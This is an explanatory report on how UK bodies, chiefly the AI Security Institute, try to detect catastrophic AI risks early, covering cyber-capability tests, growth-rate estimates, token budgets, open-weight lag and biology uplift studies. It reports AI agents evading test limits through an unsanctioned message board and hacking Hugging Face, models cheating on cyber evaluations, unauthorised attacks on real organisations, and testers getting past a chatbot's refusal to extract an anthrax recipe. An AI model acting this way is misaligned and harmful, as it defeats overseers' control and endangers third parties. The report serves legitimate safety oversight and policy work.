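# How the UK government tries to detect catastrophic risks from large language models early

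## What the UK is trying to detect, and which bodies are watching

A large language model is an AI system, trained on vast amounts of text, that can write, reason, code and use software tools. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest available at the time. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.

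The UK government wants early notice of catastrophic risks from large language models, meaning the possibility of mass casualties or national-scale disruption. Unlike a new medicine, a frontier model needs no licence before its release in Britain. The government therefore relies on a state testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), on its cyber and security agencies, on registers of national risks, and on whatever developers agree to show it. Detecting dangers in time is difficult because the models' capabilities change within months.

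### The three dangers

The list of dangers has changed little since February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said government scientists were studying how AI could help with chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, and how it could undermine human control (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

Cyber attack is the danger with the most evidence. A model that can read code well can find the flaws in it, and an agent can then exploit them. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A month later, an attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham,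 said its speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not finished when 10 Downing Street published *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Defenders can use the same skill. Government staff used frontier models in a series of internal hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, which they then patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

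The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could give someone with modest training the help that once took a specialist. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and add filters, and these measures are called safeguards. A New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, described four AISI experts testing an unnamed chatbot that had declined to explain how to make anthrax. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The exercise is good evidence that a determined expert can get past safeguards, but much weaker evidence that a reader of the recipe could make the weapon, since laboratory work goes wrong in ways that no recipe covers.

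Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Nothing on that scale has happened, but smaller events point towards it. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The concern for the future is that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) judged that, on the present course, capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. It also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,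 calls for global action*.

These dangers overlap in practice. The agents that escaped their restrictions in July also hacked an outside company, so one event was evidence about both cyber capability and control. But the dangers differ a lot in how much warning they are likely to give. Cyber attacks happen every day, and a worsening trend shows up in many small incidents before a large one. A biological attack might have no smaller precursors, so nearly all the warning would have to come from tests and expert judgement.

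### Warning time and response time

Detecting a dangerous capability early helps only if warning time is longer than response time. Warning time runs from detection until the capability can do serious harm, and response time runs from detection until protective measures work.

In an invented example, testers find on 1 January that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of a common type of water-treatment plant. The developer adds safeguards and releases the model in March. On 1 July another company publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards anyone can remove, so the warning time is six months. From 1 January, ministers and the water regulator take two months to agree on what to ask for, and the water companies take another six to replace the vulnerable equipment, so the response time is eight months. The plants are exposed for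 two months, even though the testers were right and reported at once.

Either earlier testing or faster replacement of the equipment would have left enough time to respond. If the testers had found the same ability three months sooner by examining a checkpoint, a version of the model saved earlier in its development, the warning time would have been nine months and the response time eight. If the companies had replaced the equipment in three months instead of six, the response time would have been five months and the warning time six. If progress had been faster and the downloadable model had appeared on 1 April, the original warning time would have been only three months. Earlier testing alone would have raised it to six months, still less than the eight needed, while faster replacement alone would have cut the response time to five months, still longer than the three available. Both changes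 would have been needed, giving six months of warning for a five-month response.

Both intervals start at detection, so the test is whether protection is in place before the harm is possible. The two are still worth separating because different people control them. Testers and developers can lengthen the warning, while departments, regulators and businesses can shorten the response. Faster AI progress shortens the warning but does not by itself speed up the response. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology was moving compared with the institutions that have to respond to it.

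Figures for either interval are scarce. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. That count starts only once a weakness has been identified, so it leaves out the time officials need to understand a new kind of threat and decide what to do about it. It also covers only the government's own systems, and not, for example, a water company's.

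Some incidents are discovered only after they happen. Neal Swaelens, who runs the firm Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian health portal took months to come to light. Such a late discovery may help prevent only later incidents. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said in a statement issued by the centre after the summer's incidents that detection after the fact will not be enough on its own.

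### From the 2023 taskforce to the AI Security Institute

Britain's system began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three leading AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even these three. That year the government set up a taskforce on frontier AI under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to bring technical expertise into the civil service. Sunak announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in November.

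The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that "Security" better reflected the focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He told it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, open or closed, and set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

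How much changed is debatable. In DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. (DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, housed the institute at the time.) Loss of control, the risk that the word "security" fits least well, stayed on the list, and Kyle's letter gave a paragraph to the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves. The criminal misuse team did widen the remit to include fraud and abuse imagery, which do grave harm but are not catastrophic risks in the sense used here. Work on them draws on the institute's resources too.

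### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

AISI tests leading models before and after release, publishes some of its findings, and advises ministers, security agencies and allied governments. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT's annual report (2026), though the agreements are voluntary.

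AISI is a unit inside a government department and has no regulatory power, so it cannot approve or ban a model. Its findings have an effect only if someone else acts on them, often the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, described companies repairing weaknesses his team had reported. AISI's researchers are not told how developers train and build their top models. The institute also keeps much of its own research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. There are good reasons not to publish a working method for extracting weapons instructions, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how early AISI's warnings come.

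The absence of powers follows from a wider policy. An MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government believes the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role is to build evidence and inform decisions. Regulation at the point of use roughly means that the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks. This approach suits a faulty diagnostic tool but does little to control an agent that attacks another company during a test, before it has any customers.

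When Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. Descriptions of AISI as part of DSIT date from before this change. It is less clear which department is responsible for AI regulation. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that it went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), but the Cabinet Office's announcement named no department for it.

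The AI Security Institute (AISI) has just over 100 technical staff, according to the official figure. It also employs policy, operations and strategy teams, but the government's published figures do not include a total. The "roughly 100 employees" reported by The New York Times probably counts only technical staff. Employees below the senior leaders earn up to about £145,000, and many of the institute's staff turned down far larger pay packages at AI companies.

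In mid-2026, AISI put its budget at £66 million a year. The June 2025 Spending Review had set aside £240 million for it, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and The New York Times put the total backing at £360 million, which presumably includes that sum. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for testing new systems, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say what period the new money covers, so its effect on the annual budget is unknown. At the existing rate, it would pay for a little under two years. AISI's funding is generous by government standards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

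AISI has been through upheaval despite its funding. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported a warning from Hogarth, now AISI's chair, that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. At the end of September, Leung stepped down as chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair, and a new adviser will follow "in due course", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

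### The other bodies

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the UK's technical authority on cyber threats, including those involving AI. It sees attacks on real networks, while AISI mostly sees models in testing. It has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC publishes guidance and helps organisations under attack, but it is not a regulator and cannot order companies to fix their systems. The October Budget gave it £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI tools to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

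The Cabinet Office's COBR Directorate runs the system that ministers and officials use to coordinate the response to a national emergency. It brings the right people together, but legal powers and specialist knowledge stay with the lead departments. Each kind of emergency on the government's risk registers has one lead department, which takes charge of preparing for it and responding to it. For example, the Department of Health and Social Care leads on pandemics and the Home Office leads on terrorist attacks.

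AI cuts across this division, because the same model might help a hacker, a poisoner and a fraudster. Dan Jarvis, the security minister at the Home Office, leads a cross-government programme against cyber attack. Jarvis, Narayan and Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), jointly lead the effort to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026). The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, works with AISI on science with both peaceful and military uses.

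The government's announcements suggest that until late 2026 no body was specifically responsible for dealing with an AI agent that had escaped human control. In October, Narayan asked DCMS, the NCSC and AISI to develop ways of containing such incidents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the Budget then provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to them.

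Narayan has attended Cabinet since July, in a post that spans the Cabinet Office and DBIST. An AI Taskforce at the centre of government drives overall strategy, and on 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. AISI therefore has a shorter route for getting a warning to the top of government than it had in 2025.

It is less clear how a minister can act on this information. In September the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan in the House of Commons whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The following month Narayan promised to legislate wherever necessary and urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that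 the October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

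## Tests of cyber capability and its rate of growth

Cyber attack is the easiest of the three dangers to test for, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. AISI has measured models' hacking skills since 2023 and published its first overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report drew on two years of research into more than 30 systems and also covered chemistry and biology, autonomous work, loss of control, safeguards and the effects of AI on society. AISI pooled the results to show trends without ranking models or developers, and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

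Models' hacking ability has improved steeply. They completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half of them by late 2025. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one task usually requiring more than ten years' experience. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

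Scores like these show that models are getting better, but they give officials little idea of how long the country has to prepare. AISI therefore measures how quickly the length of the tasks that models can complete is growing.

### How AISI estimates the growth rate

AISI tests models' cyber capability with a suite of short, self-contained hacking exercises. In each, the model must find a weakness in an isolated target system, exploit it and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Some exercises require reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code), while others involve attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the suite had 96 tasks by July 2026, of which AISI used 70 for comparisons over time. A technical person with little knowledge of security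 could typically solve 18 of those 70. Another 25 were suited to people with one to three years' experience, 19 to people with three to ten, and eight to experts with more than ten.

AISI defines the length of each task as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low.

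Each model then attempts the tasks, and AISI records how often it succeeds. Every attempt has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write. (Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a model processes.) For the growth estimates, the limit is 2.5 million tokens per task.

Models tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, and AISI fits a curve to that decline. The method comes from METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. In its usual form the curve is:

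chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L / H)^b)

Here L is the length of the task in human expert time, H is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it achieves a chosen success rate. This is H for a 50% success rate and H × (1/4)^(1/b) for 80%, the rate AISI now concentrates on. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

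The choice of success rate therefore makes a large difference. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the horizon of the best models at over an hour by mid-2025, based on a 50% success rate. AISI later gave a figure of 16 minutes, based on an 80% success rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Sonnet 4.5 was also weaker at hacking than the strongest model of its time. The 16-minute figure means that the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each.

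To get from horizons to a growth rate, AISI takes the models that were the most capable at the time of their release and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. Such a curve assumes that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If the doubling time is d months, then over t months the horizon grows by a factor of:

2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.7 months. The estimates appear to cover different periods. The eight-month trend in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month trend begins in late 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The shorter doubling time therefore probably reflects faster growth since late 2024, which the longer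 average partly hid, rather than a sudden acceleration over the winter. AISI had also described eight months as an upper bound.

The newer estimate does not depend on any single model. When AISI left models out one at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. This agreement makes it less likely that the trend is specific to AISI's tasks, although the two organisations use much the same method, so any flaw in it would affect both estimates.

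### A worked example

Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the two doubling times give these horizons:

| Months later | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 6 | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 12 | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| 24 | about 2 hours | about 9 hours |

After six months, the two trends are still close enough that an official might not care which is right. After two years, a model would be able to do a couple of hours of an expert's work under one trend and more than a full working day's under the other.

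Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, roughly six months after Sonnet 4.5. On the faster trend, the horizon would have been about 40 minutes by then. But Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the usual token cap. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same month, solved five of the six on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

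This calculation is an illustration, not AISI's forecast. It starts from a model that was behind the leaders in hacking, which makes the later jump look larger. It also treats a perfect score on six long tasks as an eight-hour horizon, although the horizon comes from a curve fitted to the whole suite. But AISI's own analysis, which avoids both problems, found that the two models substantially outperformed the 4.7-month trend. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

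AISI made the 4.7-month estimate internally in February but didn't publish it until May, by which time two models had already overtaken it. Ministers may well have heard sooner, but a company that planned its defences from the published figures would have used the eight-month estimate until May.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Short exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to carry out many steps in sequence across several machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a many-step attack. In "The Last Ones", the model begins with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and needs 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

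Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. AISI reported in April that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part of "Cooling Tower", so its failure to complete that range showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

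AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. It was the first model to finish both ranges. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts each, a rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence, since even one success shows that a model can do something no model had done before. AISI concluded that its picture of the frontier can change noticeably without a new model being released. This is a problem for a system built around releases, because if a developer keeps training a model after handing over a checkpoint for testing, the government's assessment may already be too low by release day.

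By the summer, AISI had added a harder range, "Doing Life", which resembles "The Last Ones" but has some basic defences. Every machine runs anti-virus software, AISI has switched off outdated network protocols, and machines must sign their traffic cryptographically so that an intruder cannot tamper with it. AISI tested early checkpoints of Claude Opus 5 on all three ranges, and Anthropic included the findings in its report on the model. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts. On "Doing Life" it reached step 22 of 23, one further than Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, though on average it completed fewer steps than either. It did not finish "Cooling Tower".

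AISI judged from these results that Opus 5 could attack a small company's network if the network had weak security and the model was already inside it. The "Doing Life" attempts also suggest that anti-virus software and sensible settings do not stop such an attack when nobody is responding to it. Within about four months of a model first completing "The Last Ones", one model completed it in most attempts.

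### Where the tests run out

The suite of short tasks has become too easy for the best models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks they faced. AISI therefore cannot tell how quickly their reliability would fall on tasks that take an expert two days or a week, so the estimates for these models have very wide upper margins of error.

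Even below that ceiling, there is little evidence. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. Six other tasks might have been much harder or easier for a model, and other experts might have been faster or slower. So the estimates are least certain for long, difficult operations, which matter most for a catastrophic attack.

These weaknesses undermine the estimated growth rate more than the basic warning. In April, AISI could tell ministers that a model had taken over a simulated company network for the first time, which was true whatever the doubling time. The jump prompted international warnings. But AISI could not say how fast capability was now growing, because the suite no longer had tasks hard enough to measure it.

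The ranges, by contrast, make attacks easier than they would be in many real organisations. The system records suspicious activity, but no defenders act on it, so an attack that sets off every alarm can still get full marks. The model also receives a starting point and an objective, so it does not have to choose a victim or break in from outside. AISI plans to add active defenders. Until it does, the results will be much better evidence of what a model could do to a badly protected organisation than to a well-run bank.

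Sceptics also point to the lack of real-world harm. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on the Mythos models in June 2026, noted their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to anyone who expected disaster within weeks, but weaker evidence that the ability is harmless. The public version of a closed model comes with safeguards, which AISI's capability tests are meant to exclude, and criminals need time to build new tools into their operations. The lack of a catastrophe in the spring was also a poor guide to the autumn, because by October AI models had found the flaws in PHP that forced websites offline around the world.

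AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which may inflate some scores. In July 2026, agents in a routine cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### How the token budget changes the result

AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years, and it accepts that the cap understates what they can do. In July 2026 it published an estimate of the shortfall, in *More compute, more capability* and in a technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computing power that a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to during training.

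For the cyber part, the researchers allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on 71 of the short tasks and up to 100 million on "The Last Ones". Each model had five attempts at each task and was told whether it had succeeded, but received no hints about partial progress. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept the set-up simple, so even these results are a lower bound on what a determined user could achieve with the same models.

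About 8% of the short tasks were solved only when models had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, twelve times the standard cap of 2.5 million. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

A cap on tokens distorts the results because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that runs out of tokens gets the same result as one that lacks the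 skill.

The cap also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released in the year to July, the trend at 50 million tokens was about 60% steeper than the trend at 2.5 million. A slope 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. AISI has not published the 2.9-month figure, and it measured the 4.7 months over a longer period, so the calculation is only a guide to the size of the effect.

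Going from two hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, testers who used only the small budget would see a 14-hour horizon about 13 months after testers who used the large one. A larger budget for each test could therefore give more warning than getting access to a model a few weeks earlier.

The extra spending is modest by an attacker's standards. According to AISI, an attempt on "The Last Ones" with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at Anthropic's list prices. At the same rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2, and a criminal gang trying to get into a company's network would be unlikely to stop there. McFadyen and colleagues point out that tests with small budgets are still useful for showing what people with few resources could do, while tests with large budgets show what a well-funded group could do.

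The 14-hour figure needs some caution. In May, AISI said that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate horizons. In July it used a form of regression that pulls estimates away from extreme values, but 14 hours is still longer than the longest task in the May suite, which was 12 hours, so the figure depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve. The two-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more under the same cap. Failures on shorter tasks may explain this, since they can lower a fitted horizon, but AISI does not say. The finding that larger budgets reveal more ability is much more certain than either figure.

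AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives a trustworthy result, and to learn whether runs with small budgets can predict the results of runs with large ones.

### How far open-weight models trail

A closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers reach it through a website or app, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users and improve the safeguards. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A dangerous ability is therefore much harder to contain once an open-weight model has it.

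To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, AISI finds the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On the cyber ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's overall estimate of the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

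The range result is the weaker evidence, since AISI has only a few ranges. GLM-5.2 may have stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going, and the result doesn't show which. The choice of test can also greatly affect how far behind a model appears. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading hacking model even when new.

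Open-weight models were also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers repeated the request until it complied.

The lag matters because it limits the warning time for misuse by outsiders. If AISI detects a dangerous ability p months before a closed model is released, and an equally capable open-weight model appears L months after that release, then p + L months pass between detection and the moment when anyone can use the ability without safeguards. If p is one month and L is between four and seven, the total is five to eight months, while the response alone took eight months in the earlier example of the water-treatment plants.

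p + L is closer to an upper limit than to an expected value, because harm can happen sooner in other ways. Attackers may get around a closed model's safeguards or steal the model. The lag also gives no protection against a developer's own agents, such as those that hacked Hugging Face in July while the developer was still testing them.

If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in the four to seven months that an open-weight model takes to catch up with the best closed ones. An organisation with access to the newest closed models could therefore search its own systems for vulnerabilities with a better tool than most attackers have. This helps only if it uses the time to fix what it finds.

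AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured might not hold for the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because the open-weight models it tested had caught up only with earlier models. Kimi K3 offered an early check on this. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

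Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. By that average, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which put it about five months behind. But it completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do that, and Anthropic had announced it less than four months before Kimi K3's weights were due to be published.

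Which of these comparisons matters more depends on the target. On an unmonitored network, an unreliable attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. On a well-monitored network, the failed attempts would probably alert someone. One success in ten attempts also gives only a very rough estimate of the true success rate.

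Kimi K3 was further behind the leading models in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The two institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks.

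### Models released since September 2026

AISI's public growth estimates have not kept up with the newest models. Its blog listed no new time horizon or doubling time between the July work and 26 October 2026. Much of the public evidence on the latest models' cyber skills comes from their developers and from private testing firms.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the flaws in that benchmark are public, Astra might have seen material about them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution on these far more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far fewer tokens. During the test it also found and used two zero-days (flaws the software's maintainers did not yet know about), which memorised answers cannot explain. OpenAI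 ran these tests with a special form of access, and the standard version of Astra is configured differently.

The security firm Irregular, which has worked with AISI on token budgets, also tested the model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Irregular judged that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, though it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% for evasion, or getting past defences, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra had improved much more at exploiting flaws than at avoiding detection, so active monitoring may remain effective for longer than software that relies on having no undiscovered flaws.

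Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest models it has released for cyber work. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests it reported. These are Anthropic's own tests, so their results cannot be used to extend AISI's trend line.

If open-weight developers stay four to seven months behind, a model with Astra's hacking ability will become free to download between January and April 2027. AISI measured that lag before Astra existed, and the actual date could be earlier or later.

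## Tests in biology, chemistry and self-replication

A computer can check whether a model has broken into a network, but directly testing whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon would be unsafe, because it would mean making one. AISI therefore tests separate skills that such a project would need. In the most basic tests, models answer written questions. In more advanced ones, they write instructions for experiments and work out why experiments have failed. In the most advanced, novices attempt real laboratory work, some with AI and some without. The more advanced tests are closer to what an attacker would have to do, but take longer to run.

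### Written tests against experts

AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI, models first beat the biologists in the first quarter of 2024 and the chemists in the third quarter. By late 2025 the best biology score was about 60% higher than the experts' 38%, or roughly 61% of the marks.

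These scores are weak evidence of what an attacker could do. Experts wrote the questions, whereas a novice would have to work out what to ask. A patient reader could also have found much of the knowledge before chatbots existed. But software can mark the answers, so AISI can run the questions on every new model and get an early but vague sign of change.

Writing a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, is closer to practical help. AISI set models three such tasks, in bacteriology, virology and chemistry, and used other models to mark the results out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks something essential and would not work. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI checked a selection of these in a laboratory, which makes the marks more credible than marks from models alone, but it did not show that a novice could have followed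 them.

AISI also compared non-experts who had frontier models with non-experts who had only the internet. Both groups wrote protocols for a virology procedure. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so the success rate rose by a factor smaller than 4.7. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 34%. If 50% had succeeded, it would be 82%. Either increase would be substantial, but the result covers only writing a protocol, not carrying it out.

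Troubleshooting is perhaps the most worrying of the skills tested in writing, because experiments often fail and a beginner usually needs someone experienced to explain why. AISI's experts scored 44% on its biology troubleshooting questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first outscored them in mid-2024. By the time of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested did better than the experts, and the best scored almost 90% higher.

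Models took longer to learn to troubleshoot from pictures. AISI showed them images that a struggling novice might send, such as a contaminated dish or an odd instrument reading. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on the three tasks, and models first beat them in mid-2025. Until shortly before then, a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would have given much better advice than the models.

Models still had trouble combining these skills. In a computer-based genetic design exercise, they could find the information they needed in online databases, even from vague instructions, but struggled to turn it into a complete design. An attacker would have to complete many more steps than the exercise covered, most of them away from a computer.

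### Novices in the laboratory

According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities in early 2025. There are good reasons to doubt that such scores mean a novice with o3 would do far better in a laboratory than a novice without it. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and a novice may miss a wrong answer that an expert might notice. Some laboratory skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy, are also hard to learn from text.

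AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with only the internet answered about 5% of the problems correctly, while novices who also had language models answered over 17% correctly. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the averages were about 5% without the models and 28% with them.

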